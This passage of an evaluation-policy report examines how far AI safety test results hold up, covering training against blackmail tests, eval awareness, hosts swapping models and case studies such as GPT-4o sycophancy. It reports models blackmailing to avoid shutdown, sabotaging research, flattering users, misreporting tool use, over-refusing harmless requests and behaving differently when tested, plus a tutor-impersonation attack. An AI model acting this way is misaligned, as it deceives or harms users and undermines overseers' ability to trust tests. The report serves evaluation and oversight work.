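| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board committee to check compliance |

These commitments are still voluntary, and there is no date by which the auditors must finish. The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies can hire their auditors a month before they must have the minimum standards they will be audited against. The auditors could use that time to influence the standards, which would probably improve them, but they would then be judging the company against rules they had helped write.

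The White House statement, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), says only that the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January, so a company could miss that date without breaking its word. Kupor has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance and bring enforcement cases. This would strengthen the third layer, but in October the task force was still considering how the government could verify companies' claims.

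The EU's Code of Practice goes somewhat further, requiring developers that sign it to get independent outside evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. It calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues note that it does not explain what that means in practice. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside testing of Chinese models before their release. An integrator that picks one of the Chinese models in Microsoft's catalogue may therefore have to rely on the developer's own tests, although if the model is open, the integrator can download it and hire someone to examine it.

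The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft from June, contains a subtitle on independent verification, but Congress has not required outside evaluation.

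## Experiments on whether a test result carries over

Where no law requires outside evaluation, a buyer mostly relies on results that the vendor obtained under its own conditions. Researchers have measured how well such results hold up by changing one condition and retesting. They have changed how the model was trained, the software around it, the company that runs the test, and the server that runs the model.

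### Training on cases like the test

In 2025, Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers measured how often the model misbehaved in three scenarios that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

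The researchers first generated scenarios that closely resembled the test, kept about 10,000 in which the assistant resisted the temptation, and trained the model on them. This helped less than they expected. They then rewrote the training answers so that the assistant also explained its ethical reasons, which helped much more. The amounts of training data below are in tokens, the pieces of words that models process.

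| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with reasons explained | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on scenarios like the test cut misbehaviour on the test from 22% to 1%, but it didn't reduce misbehaviour in a separate set of automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. A buyer who saw only the test result would wrongly think that Anthropic had solved the problem. Training on the advice set produced better results in those audits, although the set was much less like the test. In the advice set, a user has the dilemma and the AI gives guidance, whereas in the test the AI has the dilemma itself.

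The same thing happened with a released model. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the test, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this kind of training is risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without doing much to fix it.

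In a smaller Anthropic experiment, researchers trained models on different descriptions of values, then on identical examples of preferences about cheese. The models later expressed different preferences about art, literature and transport. A test made up of questions like the cheese examples would probably have missed this difference.

These results support using held-out tests, whose cases the developer has not seen. A vendor's score on a test that resembles the model's training data is good evidence of how the model performs on that test, but weak evidence of how it performs on anything else. The hospital's private questions avoid this problem, except for any that the integrator has already used to fix the assistant.

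The experiment is limited as evidence for buyers because Anthropic studied its own older models and a kind of misbehaviour that a hospital's chat assistant has little opportunity for. Kutasov and colleagues also think that direct training is sensible for narrow problems, such as one specific jailbreak. The hospital's rule about doses is fairly narrow, so the integrator could reasonably train the assistant on it directly. The hospital would then need new, differently worded questions to find out whether the assistant had learned the rule or only the examples.

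The hospital's own result can also fail to carry over. If the assistant passes 300 questions about medicines and surgery, the hospital has learned little about how the assistant would answer questions from the maternity ward.

### Changing the software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the two setups the organisation uses to test models. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work.

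The same model can get very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 with different test setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with the adapted one, at a cost of $19,000. The blogger thezvi, quoting ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), gives 70.3% and 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. The newer model scored 7.6 points higher than the older one on the standard setup, while switching to the adapted setup raised the newer model's score by about 30 points and the older one's by about 37.

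OpenAI had already seen the effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled after OpenAI turned on the two features of the adapted setup. In one game, no leading model got past the first level with the official setup, while Sol completed all six with OpenAI's.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, cites the higher score, 99.9%. That is a fair measure of what the model can do, but an integrator that doesn't preserve the model's reasoning between requests may get performance on long tasks closer to the lower score.

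ARC-AGI-3 measures capability, so neither score shows how safe the model is. But the gap between them matters for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a tester with a poor setup could conclude that a model can't do something it can. A low score on a weapons test is reassuring only if the tester's setup was at least as good as one that a determined attacker could build. The size of the gap probably doesn't carry over to such tests, since keeping earlier reasoning should help much more in a long game than on a single question about a laboratory protocol.

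Non-technical changes to a test's setup can also change a safety score. Kutasov and colleagues ran a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 could sabotage cancer research, and varied only the name of the AI in the story. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. They think the model partly drops its safety-trained character when the story is about some other AI.

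An integrator might well call the hospital's assistant "Ada" and never mention Claude. The experiment used a contrived scenario and an older model, so it doesn't show that Ada would give worse advice about medicines. But its result is still a good reason to run the 300 questions with the name and instructions patients will encounter.

### Changing the company that runs the test

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results on the same day in August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) describes its tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its filters for the other, so the results apply to the models and not to ChatGPT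 or the Claude app.

Neither company's models did clearly better in that company's own tests. Anthropic used one version of Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models and another to score them. It concluded that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse, and often gave detailed help with requests about drugs or bombs. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them too readily. But o3 refused harmless requests more often than the others, in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with under 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

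OpenAI found that the Claude models were the best at following the application's instructions when a user's request conflicted with them, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions designed to provoke invented facts, while o3 gave more correct answers but also more false ones. None of the models had access to web search.

A hospital might prefer Claude's caution, while a research service might find it useless, so they could disagree about which model did better even if they agreed on all the numbers.

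Some of the differences came from the test software, which Anthropic had built for Claude. It passed tool requests as plain text, although OpenAI's models have a dedicated mechanism for them. As a result, GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations. Bowman and colleagues don't think this affected their main findings on misuse and sycophancy, but it made their most complicated scenarios hard to interpret.

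OpenAI ran a jailbreak test of 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations, and scored the answers with an automated grader. Claude seemed slightly less resistant than o3, but when OpenAI's staff read the answers, they found that most of the apparent gap came from grading errors. One prompt asked how a landlord could hide his prejudice against tenants. Claude Opus 4 described lawful ways to screen tenants, and the grader counted this as a failure because Opus 4 hadn't refused outright. Anthropic's staff would probably have had a stronger motive to look for such mistakes, so OpenAI deserves credit for reporting them.

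One of OpenAI's tests resembles the hospital's problem. OpenAI told a model to act as a maths tutor and never give away the answer, and then users tried to talk it into doing so. When OpenAI put the rule in the developer message, a slot for instructions that its models have and Claude models don't, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 and GPT-4.1 rose to above 0.75. Where the hospital's integrator puts the rule about doses could therefore affect how often the assistant breaks it.

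The most successful attack on the tutor was a calm message from someone who claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating its teaching. It worked on all but one of the models. The hospital could add a similar case to its benchmark, in which a patient claims to be a nurse checking the assistant's answers.

The companies ran different tests on different models, so the exercise did not cleanly isolate the effect of who does the testing. Both warned readers against precise comparisons. Anthropic expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of its safety work because they take a lot of organising.

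*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, June 2026) reports a comparison that didn't need the companies to coordinate. Sheahan and Carroll sent 10,000 prompts from WildChat, the public collection of chats, to 15 models from four companies and used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge which answers were misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long, high-stakes test conversations. Eleven models appeared in both rankings, which put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order.

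The two rival companies' methods agree surprisingly well. But Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, suggest the less impressive explanation that both may mostly measure general quality, such as whether a model follows instructions and admits uncertainty. They also concede that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed when they switched the judge to o3, but o3 is an OpenAI model too. The agreement is still some reason to trust such rankings for a shortlist, since they seem to depend little on who made them.

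### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

A test result also carries over badly if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. It could behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. They asked nine leading models to classify 1,000 conversations from 61 sources. On the usual score for this task, guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for tasks in which the model acted as an agent, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026).

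Li and colleagues updated the measurement with 12 models and 746 conversations. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, so the leading models of late 2026 may well score higher.

Small differences in these scores between models mean little. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model could understate a model's ability by up to 0.08, which is more than half the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The source of the real conversations also mattered, because every judge rated those written by Claude as more natural.

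The scores measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked, not whether it thinks about this unprompted or acts on it. Li and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that awareness of a test can affect behaviour. When researchers altered the internal signals linked to that awareness, the models' safety-related behaviour changed. Reading a model's reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it recognises a test, because it may do so without writing it down. The problem may also be growing, since Anthropic's newest models voiced suspicion of tests more often than its earlier ones.

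Tests drawn from real traffic seem to look much less like tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives the detailed results behind OpenAI's replay method, in which a new model answers the last message of an old conversation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify conversations as tests or real use, and separately searched the new model's reasoning for thoughts about being graded or supervised.

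| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning about grading or supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT use | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for deceptive behaviour | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| Public coding test | 100% | 29.06% |
| Public maths test | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| Private question-and-answer test | 98.89% | 0.84% |

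The private test was almost as easy to recognise as the public ones, so keeping a test secret doesn't make it look like a real conversation. GPT-5.2 mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file named "solution.py". When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The result may not hold for newer models or harder tasks. When OpenAI replayed coding work with Astra, the model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested nearly 12 times as often as in the original traffic. Some of that gap could be because a different model had handled the original work. The rest may come from the replay, since coding tasks depend on files and tools that are hard to reproduce.

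The hospital's chat assistant is used more like ordinary ChatGPT than like a coding agent. If the hospital keeps patients' wording and spelling and sends the questions through the normal interface, its benchmark should look much more realistic than an exam. But no experiment here tested a hospital's questions, and the 40 emergencies that staff wrote themselves are more likely to look artificial. The hospital could mix its test cases with real conversations and ask a model which are which. Li and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell when asked directly is unlikely to notice on its own. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

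### Forecasts from past conversations

A test can look realistic and still give the wrong answer. OpenAI checked its replays by comparing their forecasts with what its models did after release. For comparison, it also tested forecasts from "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the rate of a bad behaviour later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 cases, while challenging prompts did so in 7, little better than chance.

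This is a serious problem for challenging prompts, which are a standard part of safety reviews. A set of only difficult cases can show that a model still has a weakness, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users will encounter it. This supports the hospital's choice of a random sample of patients' questions.

Replays did less well against a much simpler forecast, which assumed that the new model would behave exactly like the old one. They were more accurate for 11 of 20 kinds of behaviour, but no more accurate overall. Where the rate of a behaviour changed a lot, they were more accurate in 8 of 11 cases. A hospital would therefore gain most from replaying old conversations when the integrator replaces the model, and less after a minor update.

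The worst forecast was 21 times too low. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.4 would show a behaviour it calls "calculator hacking" in 1.7 of every 100,000 messages, and the real rate was 35.2. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum and then presents the result as if it had searched for it. OpenAI traced most of its large errors to differences between its test environment and the real service, while changes in users' habits mattered less. Without the differences in environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

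Realistic tests are harder to build for assistants that use tools. An assistant that can cancel appointments shouldn't cancel real ones during a test, so the tester has to imitate the appointment system. Williams and colleagues studied this problem using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They had one model invent the tools' responses and another guess which of two sessions was real. At first, the second model mistook the imitation for the real session 11.6% of the time. When the first model could also use a copy of the code, the original session and records of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

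Outsiders can use the method, but with less precision. Sheahan and Carroll used old public chats from WildChat to forecast 19 kinds of misbehaviour in five OpenAI models, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. Outside testers usually have to judge responses without seeing the model's reasoning, but this raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The errors were about 37 times larger for behaviours linked to agents, such as lying about tools or pretending to have finished a job, so these chats are a poor basis for testing an assistant that books appointments.

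The hospital will have better test material than WildChat once its own assistant has been running for a few months. It could remove personal details from the assistant's conversations and replay them before each change of model. This test would still miss failures too rare to appear in the sample and uses that patients haven't thought of yet.

### Detecting a different or altered model

All of these results can become irrelevant if the host serves a different model from the one it names. A customer's benchmark might not reveal the switch. Suppose the hospital's model fails on 1% of questions, and the host sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model that fails on 5%. The expected number of failures in 300 questions would rise only from 3 to 4.2, a difference the hospital could not distinguish from chance. Researchers therefore look for differences in the wording of answers instead of counting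 failures.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced a widely used approach for this. The tester sends the same prompts many times to the host and to a trusted copy of the model. It then measures how similar the answers are, for example by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. If *S* is the average similarity, the distance between the host and the trusted copy is

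*D* = *S*(copy, copy) + *S*(host, host) − 2 × *S*(copy, host)

Suppose two answers from the copy match at 20 positions on average, and so do two answers from the host, but an answer from the copy and one from the host match at only 15. Then *D* is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. *D* would be close to zero if both were running the same model with the same settings. To check whether chance could explain a distance of 10, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and counts how often a distance at least that large appears.

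Gao and colleagues' test typically had a 77.4% chance of detecting a compressed or watermarked model from about 10 answers to each of 25 prompts. They then tested 31 services from companies that hosted Meta's open Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's original model, while chance alone would explain only one or two. Each check cost less than $1.

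A difference does not prove that a host is cheating, since the host may have compressed the model to save money, added a watermark, or made a mistake in the settings. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) studies how hosted open models vary because each company puts its own infrastructure and interfaces around the same model. Even so, some of the Llama services were further from the original than a different model would have been, so their customers could not safely rely on tests of the original.

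Cai and colleagues (2025) tested how easily a dishonest host could substitute a smaller, older or compressed model without being detected. Simple comparisons of outputs could fail, because an honest service's outputs also vary. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that if the test prompts look unusual, the host can recognise them and send only those to the real model.

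Unofficial resellers are the riskiest case. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they get it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues examined 24 model offerings from three popular resellers. Eleven (46%) failed an identity check, and another three (12.5%) differed substantially from the official version.

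Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of the questions in a medical exam benchmark through Google's official service, but only about 37% through the resellers. In safety tests, the resellers' models ranged from somewhat less harmful than the official model to almost twice as harmful. A vendor's safety review would be almost useless to a customer of such a reseller.

These shares don't apply to all hosts. Gao and colleagues tested open models more than two years ago, and Zhang and colleagues chose undocumented resellers, leaving out official channels such as Microsoft's. Neither figure measures how often GPT or Claude models differ on a major cloud platform, which is what the hospital would most want to know.

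Newer tests are cheaper. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to make simple choices, such as picking a letter, number or colour, because models differ in which answers they tend to give. They ask five questions across 250 requests and compare the pattern of answers with that from a trusted service. They tested all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models and usually detected a complete swap. Each check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

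The method needs no access to the model's internals, so a customer can use it for GPT and Claude models, with the developer's own service as the reference. But Miao and colleagues found that changing the settings or hidden instructions could set off an alarm even when the model was the same. Comparing the hospital's finished assistant with the bare model would therefore make little sense. The hospital could instead compare the assistant's current answers with those it gave on the day it was approved, and ask the integrator to explain any change.

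Detecting a partial swap is harder. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, uses a copy of the claimed model to calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Legitimate changes in settings tend to shift this measure for all the answers together, so the method first corrects for a shift across the whole batch. It then raises an alarm if more answers are still very surprising than legitimate settings would normally produce.

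The researchers used cheaper models to answer 10% of 200 requests, in 16 combinations of models and request types. In 13 of them, the method detected the swap at least 69% of the time. Once the researchers had set two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, to tolerate the same range of honest settings, neither did so in any of the short-answer comparisons. Across 26 services that the researchers considered honest, the new method's false alarm rate was at most 6.9%.

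All three weak results involved the previous version of the same model, and in one of them the method detected nothing. A host that quietly keeps an older version running for some customers might therefore escape detection, and a safety review of the new version wouldn't cover the older one. The method also needs a downloadable copy of the model, so it can't check GPT or Claude.

*API-TAIL* also has more recent evidence of how much hosts vary. Of the 37 services the researchers considered for two open models, 10 used heavily compressed versions, documented that they added their own instructions, or ignored the customer's setting for randomness. A customer could have found many of these differences in the documentation or with a few test requests.

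If the test raises an alarm, the hospital should check whether the vendor has disclosed a change before accusing it of anything. For example, Anthropic openly sends some requests to an older model when Fable's safeguards block them, and a test on those topics could detect the switch. The hospital should then rerun its 300 questions, because a statistical difference in wording doesn't show whether the answers have become less safe.

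Outside tests probably can't establish which model is running if the host is trying to deceive its customers. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) concludes that audits based only on outputs often provide limited protection against realistic substitution. Cai and colleagues examined secure hardware that can verify which model is running, but the host would have to install it. Ordinary patient questions are at least harder for a host to recognise as a test than 50 requests for a random letter, so they are better prompts for the hospital's regular checks.

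## Cases in which one kind of testing caught or missed a fault

Vendors and researchers have documented a few faults in deployed products well enough to show what the vendor had tested, who noticed the problem and what changed afterwards. Most of these faults made a product less accurate or less useful, and only some put people at risk. They are still relevant to safety testing because vendors use many of the same methods to look for safety faults.

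### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic Systems supplies software to 56% of US hospitals and health systems. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe inflammatory response to an infection, so that staff can act early. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital have sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which is a conventional statistical model, not a language model.

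Epic's information sheet for its sepsis prediction model reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021, researchers at Michigan Medicine calculated an AUC of 0.63 from 38,455 hospitalisations, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. At the alert level they tested, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case.

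Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides disagreed about what to count. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, although billing differs between hospitals and departments. It also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that measure by predicting what doctors have already noticed. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of the federal health agencies and removed scores from after a clinician had intervened.

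*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (Fierce Healthcare) reports Epic's reply that its customers could find accuracy figures and information about the model's training on its customer website. Those figures would have come from other hospitals, however. An editorial published with the study called for outside validation before wide use, and for hospitals to employ data scientists who can do it.

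Other hospitals got very different results. A study of 77,582 patients by Kamran and colleagues, summarised in 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection*, found an AUC of 0.62 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The vendor's figure could therefore be accurate for one hospital and far too high for another.

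In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which customers can retrain on their own patients' records, and reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Singh and Wong had both worked on the critical 2021 study. The new version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, which roughly matched or beat Epic's figures. The old version, running in the background on the same visits, scored 0.65 to 0.84. Wong and colleagues think the old version may have scored lower partly because it used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's own suspicion of sepsis could raise the score.

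The second version still behaved differently at each site:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

With Emory's alert score of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The last row covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour, before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them from the AUC because Epic advises ignoring the model's scores in that period.

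Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how much the definition of sepsis affects the AUC. Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the Boston area, ran the model's second version for more than five months without showing the scores to clinicians. The same scores for the same patients gave an AUC of 0.94 under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, 0.89 under the main research definition, and 0.85 under the one for public health surveillance. The mix of patients also affected the AUC. About two-thirds of the visits were by people who went home from the emergency department. Among patients admitted from there, the AUC under the research definition was only 0.75.

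The same problem can arise with the hospital's chat assistant. A vendor might count an answer as unsafe only if it is medically wrong, while the hospital counts any answer that states a dose. Both could calculate their failure rates correctly from the same transcripts and get very different numbers, so the hospital should ask for the vendor's definition before comparing the rates.

Hospitals kept using the old model after the 2021 result was published. Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version, and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first. A new analysis of Epic's tools concluded that such models benefit from local validation and customisation. Epic said this was consistent with the guidance it gives customers, Vaidya reported in April 2026. Epic and its critics now agree that hospitals should test the model themselves,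 although Wong and colleagues note that many adopt such tools without doing so.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which it began to withdraw three days later. The new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI regards this behaviour as a possible safety problem, partly because many people ask ChatGPT for personal advice. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

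OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company's checks had found before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Experts talking to the model | Some thought it "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported flattery |
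| Safety tests | Mostly about malicious users, with no test for flattery |

OpenAI released an update that had good scores despite a few testers' unfavorable impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was badly suited to finding this fault, because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, and it uses the same kind of ratings to judge trials, so a model that had learned to please people would probably do well in one. Anthropic had a similar problem when it trained Claude on scenarios resembling its blackmail test, and the score improved more than the behaviour did. OpenAI thinks the ratings were only part of the cause. Several changes had each looked beneficial when staff tested them separately, but together they seem to have weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in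 check.

OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the release process did not include a test for it. OpenAI has since added one. It also committed to blocking releases over issues such as invented facts, deception or problems with personality, even when user trials look good. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference, and it promised to announce even small updates in future.

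Customers couldn't have tested the update before its release. Afterwards, they would have had only a few days to test it, so a hospital that reran its benchmark once a month would probably have missed the fault. The hospital's 300 questions might also have failed to expose it, because a flattering model can answer "When should I stop eating before surgery?" correctly. It is more likely to fail when a patient writes, "I feel much better, so I've decided to stop my tablets." The hospital could add messages in which patients propose something unwise and check whether the assistant agrees.

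### Degraded responses from Claude

A service can also get worse without any intended change to the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's serving systems that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Users began reporting problems in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these reports from ordinary complaints and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.

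One fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had set up for a version that accepts longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from software that prepares the model's calculations for a type of chip, and could make the model skip the most likely next word. An older workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause.

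The routing fault affected some customers much more than others, depending on where they bought the model. The last column of this table shows the average number of the hospital's 300 questions that would have gone to the wrong servers.

| Service | Share of requests sent to the wrong servers | Expected number out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from 5 August | 0.8% | 2.4 |
| Anthropic, worst hour on 31 August | 16% | 48 |
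| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 0.5 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | About 0.001 |

A customer testing through Google would almost certainly have found nothing, and that result would have been useless to a customer who bought the same model directly from Anthropic. The fault also affected users unevenly, which averages don't show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next messages were likely to go there too, so some people had consistently bad conversations while others saw nothing unusual.

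Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation because they limit when engineers can read conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback. A hospital that forbids its vendor to keep patients' messages also protects privacy but makes faults slower to investigate, so it should keep its own examples of bad answers, with personal details removed, to send the vendor. Anthropic has since developed tests that better distinguish working systems from faulty ones, and said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service.

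Users were ahead of the tests again in spring 2026, this time with Claude Code, the company's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that made Claude repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
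- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It removed this on 20 April.

At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's use reproduced the complaints. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug harder to find, and the company has since promised that more staff will use exactly the version that customers get. Several weeks of testing had found no harm from the 100-word instruction, but when Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, one showed a 3% drop.

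The API businesses use to access the models was unaffected. Claude Code got worse because of the software and instructions around the model, which a safety review of the model alone doesn't cover. An integrator could make the same mistake by telling the hospital's assistant to keep its answers short. Patients might like shorter answers, but the assistant might leave out the sentence that refers them to a pharmacist.

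The hospital's benchmark would catch this if the referral disappeared from many answers, but it might miss a small drop. For example, a fall from 90% to 87% good answers on 300 questions would be within the margin of error, which is about 5 points for the difference. Comparing the answers to each question before and after the change would make a small drop easier to detect, just as it helps when the hospital compares two vendors.

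Safety faults can also come from changes in routing, settings or instructions, but users are less likely to report them. Programmers can see that their tool is losing earlier context, and anyone can spot Thai characters in an English answer. But a patient usually can't tell that advice about blood thinners is wrong, and someone who has persuaded a model to help with a weapon has no reason to complain. Vendors and customers therefore can't rely on user reports to find safety faults, as they did for the faults in these cases.

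### A release that Anthropic restricted

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of a finding that no ordinary customer could have made. Before staff could use an early version widely, the company spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Tests then showed that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided to offer it only to a small number of partners, for cyber defence. It explains the decision in the model's system card, the first it had published for a model that it wasn't making generally available.

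A hospital could not have reached this decision by testing, because it had no access to the model and its questions about medicines would not have revealed the problem. Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested the model, but Anthropic made the decision.

Anthropic limited the release even though it had concluded that catastrophic risk remained low and its safety framework didn't require the restriction. The decision is to Anthropic's credit, but the framework would not have prevented a general release. Anthropic may also have gained from the decision, since announcing that a model is too powerful to sell is good publicity.

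Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered existing safeguards insufficient. Anthropic may have improved its safeguards quickly, and its testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak supports this. Commercial pressure could also have played a part, but outsiders have no good way to tell how much.

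Anthropic still offers one model under two names, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research tasks, and the gap came from tasks that set off Fable's safeguards. Ordinary customers therefore lose little on that kind of work.

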